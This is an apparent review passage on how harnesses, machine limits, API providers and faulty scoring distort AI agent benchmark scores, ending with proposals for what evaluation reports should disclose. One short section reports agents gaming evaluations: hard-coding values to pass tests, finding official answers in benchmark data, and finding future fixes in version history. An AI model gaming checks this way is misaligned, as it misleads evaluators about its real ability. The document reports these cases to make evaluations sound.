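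That figure depends on how one counts interrupted runs. A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs in the two planning harnesses, and Opus completed only about 80% of its runs there on the harder level. The gap is 14 points if the interrupted runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Leaving them out removes the fault from the comparison, but it makes the planning harnesses look better than they are if the fault struck mainly on hard questions.

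Starace had planned to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct kept a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Many GAIA questions depend on finding things on the web, so some of the advantage may come from search rather than planning. The fault did not affect Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, but the difference in tools did. Their gaps on the harder level were 17 and 6 points, respectively.

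All the models ran with private reasoning switched off, again contrary to the original plan. This does not bias the comparison, because it applied to every harness. But a written plan may help a model more when it cannot reason privately first, so the 28 points are a poor estimate of what planning would add to these models in normal use.

### Four agents on ARC-AGI-3

A comparison of four Codex-based agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games separates some features that game-playing harnesses usually combine. The first agent wrote its theory of each game as text. The second had to write the theory as an executable program. The third also received prompts to simplify its program. The fourth received those prompts too, but it also had a fixed program interface and had to check that its program reproduced everything the agent had observed.

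The fourth agent always scored highest with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more resources. Writing a program did not help by itself, since GPT-5.5 did better with text at both effort settings. Switching to a better model or a higher effort setting often raised the score more than changing the agent did. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with text alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

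These results suggest that a strong model may not need the structure that helps a weaker one. However, the games are public and older than Sol, so Sol may have seen them in training, and its results are at the benchmark's ceiling.

### The SWE-bench Pro gap

People often illustrate the effect of harnesses by citing Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 45.9% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Future AGI, a software vendor, lists four results for this model. Scale AI measured 45.89% with SWE-agent. Augment Code, another vendor, measured 49.75% with Claude Code, 50.21% with Cursor and 51.80% with Auggie, its own product. The 45.9% figure matches Scale AI's result, but none of the four results matches 55.4%.

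Different teams produced these scores, so the comparison is observational. The teams may have used different machines, time limits, prompts or versions of the tasks. Augment Code's three harnesses ran under one shared setup and scored within 2 points of each other, but even the lowest scored almost 4 points above Scale AI's result. Test conditions may therefore explain as much of the gap between teams as the harnesses do.

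The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a better comparison on the same benchmark, because one team ran both the Terminus-2 and Codex harnesses. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, while Codex has more tools.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

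The largest model leads the smallest by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would probably pay for the larger model, even though the smallest might do nearly as well in Codex.

### Why the results disagree

**Unequal budgets** explain little of the disagreement. SWE-agent usually cost more than the generalist harness on SWE-bench Verified Mini ($163 against $58 with GPT-5), but o3 cost more in the generalist harness ($586 against $483) and solved nothing there. DeepSeek V3 also cost more in the generalist harness and solved fewer tasks. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed METR's result. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks. Budgets matter when they cut runs short, as in Lewis's test with a small context window, but in most of these studies agents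 seldom reached the limits.

**Task length** is a plausible explanation, because a longer task gives the harness more opportunities to help or do harm, but the evidence for it is weak. METR's suite includes long tasks and showed no clear effect, while the same 50 short bug repairs produced gaps from −6 to 48 points depending on the model. In Starace's study, Gemini's gap grew from 6 points on the easier level to 17 on the harder one, but Claude Haiku 4.5's shrank from 23 to 20. The harder questions differ from the easier ones in more than length, so even a consistent increase would not have isolated the effect of length. None of these studies varied length while keeping difficulty the same.

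Evidence that **training with a harness** helps a model perform better in it is mixed. The GPT-5.4 models did better in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, but Codex also has better tools, and no Claude model ran in both harnesses as a control. In *Harness-Bench*, the three GPT-5.6 models did better in at least four other harnesses than in Codex, while both DeepSeek models did best in Codex. METR found no advantage from running OpenAI's or Anthropic's model in that company's own product, though it tested GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex.

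There is better evidence for the opposite effect, a penalty in an unfamiliar harness. In Goose, Qwen tried to call tools that exist only in other harnesses, and Devstral-2's score fell by almost 29 points in the harness that DeepSWE-preview had been trained in. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the OpenAI models all fell to 12% or less in the generalist harness, while Opus 4.1 still scored 42%. Familiarity may be one reason for these differences, but nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without a particular harness.

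**The weakness of the poorer harness** is the explanation that best fits the results. METR compared harnesses that all worked reasonably well with their models and found no clear difference, and Vats and Golev found gaps of at most 8 points among three established ones. The gaps above 30 points all involve a harness in which the model almost stopped working, such as o3 at 0% or Qwen at 26%. In *Harness-Bench*, leaving out each model's worst harness reduces the average gap from 6.7 to 4.0 points for the nine models other than Qwen. Removing the lowest score always shrinks a range, but this drop of two fifths is about twice what we would expect if the seven scores differed only by chance. Similarly, the harness variance in Zhang and colleagues' study halved when their deliberately bare harness was left out.

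A harness can work poorly for one model or task and well for another, as the generalist harness did on GAIA. A poor match seems to lower the scores of less capable models more. Epoch AI reports larger effects on weaker models, and in *Harness-Bench* the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). Starace's results are an exception because Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder level, but the software fault and the difference in tools make the figures for that level the least certain.

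An evaluator can therefore make the effect of harnesses look large by including one that barely works with a model, or small by including only good ones. A company choosing between two mature products should expect their success rates to differ by a few points and their costs possibly by much more. A new model in an untested harness could score tens of points lower than it would in a better one, so an evaluator should try at least one other harness before attributing a low score to the model.

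## Finding failures caused by the harness, the machine or the scoring

An average score can show that something held an agent back without showing what it was. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.3 in nine harnesses on DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Four harnesses scored between 33 and 39, four scored about 6, and one scored 13. With GPT-5.6 Sol, all nine scored between 56 and 59. So every harness can work, and GLM-5.3 can do some of the research, but something goes wrong when it runs in about half of the harnesses. The cause could be lost search results, rejected tool calls, a time limit or a scoring program that misread the answers, and the averages don't distinguish between them.

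Two runs can also get the same score for different reasons. Wang and colleagues used A2E, their software for recording and rating runs, to compare two attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at one task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The task was to make the Python package pyknotid work with a recent version of the NumPy library, and both attempts scored zero. In the Google ADK harness, the agent ran six commands to inspect the code but ran out of time before changing anything. In LangGraph, it patched the code, built and installed the package, and got the right result from the example in the package's instructions, but ran out of time before running the required tests.

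A2E's ratings differ between the two runs, though not always sensibly. The run that only inspected the code got full marks for its tool calls because all six were valid, while the run that nearly finished got zero because its last command was cut off. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harnesses, since the model and task were the same. But they compared only one run in each harness, so chance may explain some of the difference.

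### Memory and time limits

Faults in the machine often leave an error in the logs, so they are a good place to start. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began with Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores that did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of server errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. Anthropic's servers gave each container the resources that the benchmark recommends and killed any container that exceeded them, even briefly, while the leaderboard's servers allowed short peaks.

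To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

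Tripling the resources cut the error rate by 3.7 points but had no clear effect on success, because most of the agents that crashed were not close to solving the task anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Runs saved from a crash could explain less than half of that rise, even if all of them had succeeded. The rest must have come from runs that had previously finished and failed. With more memory, the agents could install large packages and run heavy test suites. Extra memory therefore mostly makes the test more reliable up to about three times the recommended amount, and makes it easier beyond that.

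A memory limit can also favour one model over another, even when both have the same limit and the same harness. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install the usual data science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A comparison under a tight limit therefore partly measures which approach a model tends to use.

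The effect is smaller on lighter tasks. When Anthropic gave agents five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, the success rate rose by 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the container is killed. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ only by chance. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points until evaluators document and match their settings.

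If a task has a time limit, an agent can take fewer steps when the model's API is slow. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect. An evaluator comparing two harnesses can alternate their runs, so that a slow hour affects both.

### API providers

Many companies offer the same open model through their own servers, and the copies do not always perform equally well. Epoch AI tested several providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model it tested. The causes it found included:

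- errors from exceeding the provider's limit on requests;
- replies that were empty or cut off, though the model had not reached its length limit;
- length limits lower than the provider advertised;
- replies that took longer than ten minutes;
- a reasoning setting that did not reach the model, so that it scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the request still failed. Epoch normally clears such errors before publishing scores, so the experiment shows what can happen when evaluators do not clear them.

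Failed requests may affect agent runs more than GPQA-Diamond, which needs only one reply per question. Suppose 1% of requests fail and the harness does not retry them. In a run of 100 requests, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Whether the run can continue then depends on how the harness handles the error. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some harnesses fail silently when they reach a request limit, and the benchmark then records a wrong answer.

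Epoch AI also found that providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. A comparison made soon after a model's release may therefore understate how good the new model is.

The model can change during a test. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old version's name on the day the new one came out. They also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy. An evaluator who tests one harness in March and another in April may unknowingly test them on different versions of the model.

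### Scoring errors and faulty tasks

Scoring programs sometimes reject correct answers, as METR found when agents lost credit for stray spaces and line breaks. A task can also be faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the airline tasks in TAU-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a written company policy. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer conflicted with the policy in nine, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was faulty in the other eight.

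Kirgis and colleagues measured the chance that an agent passes a task in all five attempts. Averaged over 13 models, it was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies only 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). One would expect such a low rate if correct answers to the faulty tasks usually failed. However, the search for faulty tasks began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was less likely to find tasks where the scoring accepted wrong answers.

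A benchmark's instructions can conflict with the harness's even when each set makes sense alone. In the web benchmark AssistantBench, the instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information. In the harness that Kapoor and colleagues used, they were to return some text and set a success field to "false". Some models followed the harness's instructions and explained what was missing, and the benchmark scored the explanation as an answer.

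### Reviewing transcripts

Finding faults in the harness, the machine or the scoring usually means reading transcripts, and few evaluators can read them all. They can start with tasks where the same model does much better in one harness than in another. If a model passes a task in nine of ten runs in one harness but only one of ten in the other, it can evidently do the task, and the failed transcripts should show what stops it. With only one run per task in each harness, many of the differences will be due to chance.

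*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests sampling other transcripts, including runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, runs that ended close to the step limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Another warning sign is an agent that fails easy tasks but solves much harder ones.

Next, a language model can scan the logs against a rubric, a written rule for what counts as a case of the problem. A narrow rule works better than asking why the agent failed. For example, one of Kapoor and colleagues' rules flags a run if the agent repeats a failed action on a web page without changing anything. The scanning model also needs the complete log, because it cannot recognise a forbidden shortcut without the instructions that forbid it.

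A person then has to check the results. Kapoor and colleagues scanned 2,184 transcripts and reviewed samples of the flagged runs for three rubrics. The flags were correct in 87% of the 49 runs reviewed on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on TAU-bench and all 31 on CORE-Bench. They did not measure how many cases the scan missed, which would have required reading unflagged transcripts.

A confirmed fault may not have caused the failures, so the evaluator should compare how often it occurs in successful and failed runs. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, 98% of failed runs had at least one tool error, but so did every successful run. Tool errors alone therefore cannot explain the failures. On AssistantBench, the scan found crashes of the browser or harness in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rubric flagged a crash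 only when the run had no final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed.

The most serious fault that Kapoor and colleagues found was in a harness for TAU-bench's airline tasks. The harness came from the benchmark's official code and put worked examples in the model's prompt. The scan revealed that some of these examples were real test tasks. By then the runs had cost about $1,000. The scores alone would not have revealed the leak, because a better harness can also raise scores. Comparing results with those from the general-purpose harness might have revealed it, since the gaps between the two would probably have been largest on the leaked tasks.

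After finding the fault, the evaluator fixes it and decides whether to rescore or rerun. If only the scoring was wrong, the saved answers are still valid and can be rescored with little effort. If the fault changed what the agent saw or could do, as the leaked examples did, the agent must run again. The correction should cover every agent and every affected task, including tasks the agent passed, because rerunning only the failures gives the agent an extra try. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all the results from the leaking harness, which was safe but removed the only harness in their study made specially for TAU-bench.

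### The bias from checking only low scores

Evaluators tend to investigate when a score is lower than they expected. This biases the corrected scores upwards, even if every correction is right. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, and the scoring program wrongly rejects five good answers and accepts five bad ones. The reported score is 50%, which happens to be correct. An evaluator who reviews only the failures corrects the five wrong rejections and reports 55%. If the evaluator does this for one disappointing model and not for the others, that model gains five points relative to them.

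Faults that raise scores are common too. In eight cases, Kapoor and colleagues' web agents came across the official answer in a copy of the benchmark's data or in a paper about the benchmark, though some of the agents did not use it. On other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. Kirgis and colleagues list similar cases in which coding agents found a bug's future fix in the project's version history.

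The remedy is to review random samples of both successes and failures from every agent. It also helps to hide the score from the reviewer, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they had language models judge whether answers on TAU-bench deserved credit.

### Model, harness or a poor match

Transcripts show what happened in one agent's runs, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the same thing happens with other models and harnesses. *When Agents Fail* combines both kinds of evidence. Its main comparisons cross four models with four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four runs of each task, though two of the benchmarks use only three of the models. Including additional tests, the study covers 52,168 runs.

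The crossed comparison narrows down the cause of a failure. If a model fails in every harness while other models succeed, the model is probably the cause. If every model fails in one harness but not in the others, the harness is the more likely cause. If every model fails in every harness, the task or the scoring may be broken. Sometimes a model fails in only one harness, and other models succeed in that harness. *When Agents Fail* describes such a model as lacking "harness-use capability" for that harness. The model may be able to solve the task but have trouble forming the tool calls, using the feedback, recovering from errors or stopping properly.

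To separate these problems from failure at the task, the study measures the valid completion rate, which is how often a run ends normally and produces a result that the scoring program can read, whether or not the result is correct. The table gives this rate and the success rate for the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take an experienced developer at least an hour.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
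|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 99% valid, 31% solved | 99% valid, 32% solved | 94% valid, 36% solved | 99% valid, 36% solved |
| MiniMax M3 | 48% valid, 31% solved | 95% valid, 63% solved | 87% valid, 52% solved | 71% valid, 31% solved |
| Kimi K2.7 | 26% valid, 16% solved | 95% valid, 49% solved | 96% valid, 42% solved | 39% valid, 11% solved |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% valid, 15% solved | 89% valid, 22% solved | 92% valid, 25% solved | 98% valid, 27% solved |

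DeepSeek almost always finishes properly but leaves about two thirds of the tasks unsolved, so it fails mostly because it doesn't repair the bug. Kimi, by contrast, finishes properly in 95% of its runs in OpenCode but only 39% in Codex. Since Kimi works well in OpenCode and Qwen finishes properly in 98% of its Codex runs, the problem is specific to running Kimi in Codex.

Invalid endings explain only part of such a gap. MiniMax solved 31% of its runs in Codex and 63% in OpenCode. All of its Codex successes came from the 71% of runs that ended validly, so it solved 43% of those. If it had solved the other runs at the same rate, its overall Codex score would have been 43%, and invalid endings would account for about 13 of the 32 points between the two harnesses.

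The study also rates how well each harness suits each model. A score of 100 means the harness gave the model's best result on every benchmark. Results from invalid runs do not count. Across models, OpenCode scores 87.5, Pi CLI 77.1, Codex CLI 73.6 and DeepAgents 64.2. OpenCode stays first when any one model or benchmark is left out, but the difference between Pi and Codex could be due to chance. Nearly all of DeepAgents' invalid runs ended abnormally, for example by crashing or running out of time, rather than finishing without a usable result, so its time limits and error recovery are the first things to check.

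A run can also end validly but accomplish little. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi scored 12 out of 100 in both Codex and Pi, although 100% of its runs in Codex and 99% in Pi ended validly. It scored 59 in DeepAgents, where 53% of its runs ended validly, and 70 in OpenCode.

The transcripts show a failure that was common in only one harness, but it explains little of the gap of up to 58 points. In 40.5% of the runs in Pi, Kimi at some point said in its private reasoning that it would take an action, but its reply contained neither a tool call nor any text. This never happened in DeepAgents, and the study found no case in OpenCode. It happened in only 6.75% of the Codex runs, yet those scored just as badly as the runs in Pi. Within both Pi and Codex, runs with the problem scored less than 1.3 points below runs without it. The main cause of the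 gap remains unknown.

### Failures that need two causes

Some failures happen only when the harness mishandles a particular reply from the model. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 255 such cases among 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects, or 8.4%. These figures count reports, so they do not show how often such failures occur in use. In 108 of the 255, the agent seemed to work normally and no error message appeared.

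In one report, Codex compacted a long history into a summary that left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. A better summary would have prevented the failure, and a model that checked the state of the files before planning probably would have too. Chen and colleagues found that users often ask for a safeguard in the harness in such cases, while developers may blame the model.

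Both can be right. A part is usually held responsible for a failure if fixing it would have prevented the failure. When fixing either of two parts would have done so, each is fully responsible and their shares add up to 200%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with a similar problem among the steps of a run by using Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. In the Codex case, this method would give all the credit to whichever part is fixed first, so the summary and the model would each average half. The shares would then add up to 100%, but a developer still couldn't tell from them which part to fix.

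### Rerunning from the point of failure

Reading a finished transcript can suggest where a run went wrong, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it. Kimi's missing actions show how easily readers can confuse the two. Agreement with human labels is also a poor test of a diagnosis. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) cite a study of existing benchmarks for finding the decisive mistake in a failed run, where a program that always named the last step would have been right 67 to 96% of the time.

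Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis by changing the step suspected of causing the failure. Their software restores the failed run to its exact state before that step, replaces the action at that step, and lets the same agent continue on its own five times. As a control, it repeats this procedure with the original action. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the repair raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. Without the control, the estimate would be 80 points, because it would count the 20% success rate that the agent achieves by luck without the repair.

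They tried this on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. The best of 13 models chose repairs worth 51.3 points on average, and there were five failures that no model could repair. When a strong model had to change the last step, its result fell by 17.1 points. So the last step was often the wrong place to intervene, even though human labels often point to it.

The same method can test a harness if the evaluator changes a component instead of the model's action. In the earlier airline refund case, the agent believed a false claim about a booking's age. An evaluator could restore that run just before the lookup, return the old tool's reply in some continuations and the more explicit reply in others, and count the wrong refunds under each. Repeating this from the same history with a second, more careful model would make it a small factorial comparison and show whether that model needs the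 better tool.

Replay works only if the evaluator can restore the environment exactly, which is seldom possible on a live website, and Kapoor and colleagues lacked the resources to do this for their thousands of runs. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that nearly always recurred when the agent repeated its original action. A brief API outage would probably not recur on replay, so evaluators still need the logs to find it. A successful repair also does not necessarily reveal the original mistake, because a good action at step 40 may make up for an error at step 10.

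## What an evaluation report should disclose

Most readers of a published score can't replay the run or swap one tool for another, so they depend on what the evaluator wrote down, which is often too little. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite. One evaluator had used the official harness and the other a custom one. The official harness's version label had also moved to different code in the meantime, so naming the official harness no longer identified a single program.

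### What the existing proposals require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum and a stricter version that earns full credit. For elicitation, the minimum is a brief account of the prompts, tools, harness and sampling strategy, such as taking the best of several answers. An evaluator who used an open-source harness need only name it. Limits on tokens and time count only towards full credit, as do settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of replies. The minimum includes a measure of statistical uncertainty but not the number of runs.

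Two reports could meet this minimum and still omit a large confound. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses and got scores 25 points apart, yet an evaluator could truthfully describe both harnesses as simple loops without extra tools.

The Harness Card of Zhang and colleagues covers the harness in more detail. It has seven layers:

- execution: the runtime, the sandbox, file and network access, and limits on steps and time;
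- tools: the list of tools, the style of their schemas, how the harness selects them, the format of errors and which errors it retries;
- context: the size limit, the order of the material, compression, retrieval, caching and any lasting memory;
- scheduling: the agent loop, the stopping rule, retries, delegation and returns to an earlier state;
- observability: what the harness logs, and whether someone can audit a failure afterwards;
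- verification: how the harness parses and checks the model's output;
- governance: permissions, the handling of secrets and the points where a human must approve an action.

Even a completed card can omit something that changes the score. For instance, none of the context fields covers retained reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' short card for their Full harness lists the tool schema as "minimal", which doesn't tell readers what text the model saw. They called each model with its provider's default settings, except for a 4,096-token output limit and a 180-second timeout. If a provider changes its defaults, anyone who repeats the test will unknowingly use different settings.

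Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that forms and checklists of this kind have seldom been widely adopted, so they built an online tool that collects published results automatically and shows readers which details are missing. Its reproducibility check looks for the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For agents, it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

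Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose that every agent evaluation report at least six items: the model with its reasoning budget, the harness, the environment, the outcomes, repeated trials with their costs, and an archive of the agent's actions. For outcomes, they would separately count the tasks an agent attempted, completed technically, completed within the rules, and completed according to an outside check. For example, an airline agent that pays a refund the rules forbid has completed the task technically but not within the rules.

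Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a scheme with five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of failures by type. The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Tools | History | Budgets | Repeated runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Brief description | No separate item | For full credit only | Uncertainty in the minimum, number of runs for full credit | Proposal |
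| Harness Card | List, schema style, selection, errors | Size limit, order, compression, retrieval, memory | Steps and time | Not on the card | Proposal, which its authors used for one experiment |
| Evaluation Cards | Only through the harness field | Only through the harness field | Output tokens, and evaluation limits for agents | Not in the reproducibility check | In use as an online tool |
| Zhu and Cai's six items | Tools and retries | Context policy and memory | Reasoning budget | Repeated trials, not only the best | Proposal |
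| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five fields | List of tools | Only through the harness version | Steps, tokens and time | How the evaluator combined runs | Proposal, which its authors used for one audit |

Context history gets the least attention, although it produced some of the largest measured effects. Memory on the test machine also gets little attention. The Harness Card includes the runtime but not its memory, and the reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards leaves out hardware.

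### Official guidance

In the United States, NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST says the draft is meant for voluntary adoption. A comment from Princeton University describes a framework in three stages, starting with clear objectives and benchmarks that fit them. The draft focuses on what models can do, and the commenters urged NIST to cover reliability as well.

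For advice on harness design, sandboxes and reliability in agent tests, the International Network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) refers evaluators to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance in some other way. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that enforcement was planned to start in August 2026 for new models and August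 2027 for existing ones.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its rule on state-of-the-art elicitation, in Appendix 3.2, covers how to test models, not what to publish. The examples that the Future of Life Institute lists from that appendix include tools, harnesses, rate limits, fine-tuning and the amount of computation a model may use on a task. Signatories must also submit a safety report before they release a model, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the report's contents. But submitting the report to a regulator doesn't make the harness settings public.

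### A minimum list

The measured effects suggest that a report on an agent's score should include at least nine items:

1. The exact model, its provider, its sampling and reasoning settings, and the dates of the runs, because a provider can serve a new model under an old name, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1.
2. The full tool schemas, in the order the model saw them, and the error messages, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by 5 points when a harness showed it all 158 tools instead of the relevant ones.
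3. The rules for retained reasoning, truncation, compaction and memory, because OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two of them.
4. The limits on tokens, steps and time, including the context window, because Lewis's way of shortening the history gained 21 points in a small window and nothing in a large one.
5. The memory and processor limits of the test machine, because a Claude model's success rate rose by 6 points when Anthropic removed them.
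6. The number of runs and an interval for the score, because even on 500 tasks the same agent's success rate typically varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.
7. How the evaluator chose and tuned the harness, and on which tasks, because the best of ten equally good harnesses can appear to score 65% on 25 tasks when the true rate is 50%.
8. Every run that the evaluator excluded, repeated or rescored, because the gap between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA was 14 or 28 points depending on how one counts interrupted runs.
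9. The transcripts, where the evaluator can release them, because a scan of transcripts revealed that one harness for TAU-bench had real test tasks in its prompt.

Publishing the code discloses much of this list if the evaluator identifies the exact version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give full marks for identifying the agent's container only when the evaluator provides a digest, a short string calculated from the container's contents. A label such as "latest" gets partial credit, because the maintainers can attach it to new contents. But code doesn't show when the runs took place, how many harnesses the evaluator tried first, or which runs they discarded.

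*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, shows that a research team can disclose most of these things. The paper prints the prompts in full, describes the agent loop and how budgets were enforced, and names the version of each model. The team fixed the marking rules before grading any of the reported runs, and released the saved runs with a website where anyone can read the transcripts. Repeating a run would not produce the same transcript, but other researchers can check the scores by grading the saved runs again.

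### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize discloses a lot about its tests, so its two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, are a useful example for testing the list. The entries below come from ARC Prize's post on Astra, its testing policy, and its code documentation, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*.

| Item | What ARC Prize discloses | What a reader still cannot know |
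|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | The model's name, six levels of reasoning effort, and a configuration file for each model | Whether OpenAI changed anything behind the name between runs |
| Tools and errors | No tools by default, the format for game moves, and a retry after an invalid structured reply | How often Astra needed a retry in the scored games |
| History, Standard harness | Astra's own notes carry forward | The private reasoning behind the notes |
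| History, Provider Adapter | Hidden reasoning carries forward, and compaction shortens long conversations | What the hidden reasoning contained |
| Limits | Token limits in the configuration file, and a policy limit of $10,000 per run | Why all twelve published costs are above $10,000 |
| Machine | Total running time in one harness relative to the other | How busy OpenAI's servers were |
| Runs | One run per score, without averaging | How much the scores would vary if repeated |
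| Choice of harness | The purpose of each harness | How much tuning each one had, and on which games |
| Excluded runs | A commitment to explain any missing effort level, and scores for all six | Whether ARC Prize restarted any games |
| Transcripts | Replays of individual games | What happened in the hidden games that produced the scores |

A sentence from ARC Prize could settle some unknowns, such as the reason for the high costs or the number of restarts. Others, such as when compaction starts, are not in the post, but a determined reader can look for them in the open code. The hidden reasoning is unavailable even to ARC Prize, which writes that "we don't see" it.

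The Provider Adapter harness scores higher than the Standard harness, but its results are harder to check. In the Standard harness, what Astra carries from one move to the next is in its visible notes, so a reader can see that it recorded a rule before using it. A Provider Adapter replay shows similar moves, but the knowledge behind them may be in reasoning that only OpenAI can read.

The online record may be incomplete in both harnesses. Each harness cuts long replies and reasoning so that the message it sends to ARC Prize's server about a move fits in 16 kilobytes. The full replies stay in recordings on the tester's machine.

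ARC Prize keeps the Semi-Private games secret, so the published replays are presumably of public games. Such replays are still valuable, especially when scores are very low. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Those scores show little except that both models failed, but the replays show the moves and reasoning behind each failure. ARC Prize published its analysis for others to use.

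Each headline score is the best of six effort levels. In the Provider Adapter, the best score is 99.9% and the average is 98.3%. Even if the levels were equally good and differed only by luck, picking the best would have added just 1.6 points. Readers can check this only because ARC Prize published all six scores.

The treatment of unfinished games could matter more. A June 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counted tasks as incorrect if the model did not produce full output. According to ARC Prize's policy, timeouts that retries can't fix are more common at high reasoning effort. If the same rule applied to Astra, a few points of the shortfall at some levels could come from timeouts rather than from its play. Disclosing the number of unfinished games would settle this.

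The policy also commits ARC Prize to labelling each ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness. The post on Astra does so, but the separate results list does not.

### How often evaluators disclose these details

Audits suggest that few published results come close to ARC Prize's level of detail. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one detail in their reproducibility check. The output token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results included the evaluation plan or the evaluation limits.

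In 180 cases, the developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, while the developers supplied none.

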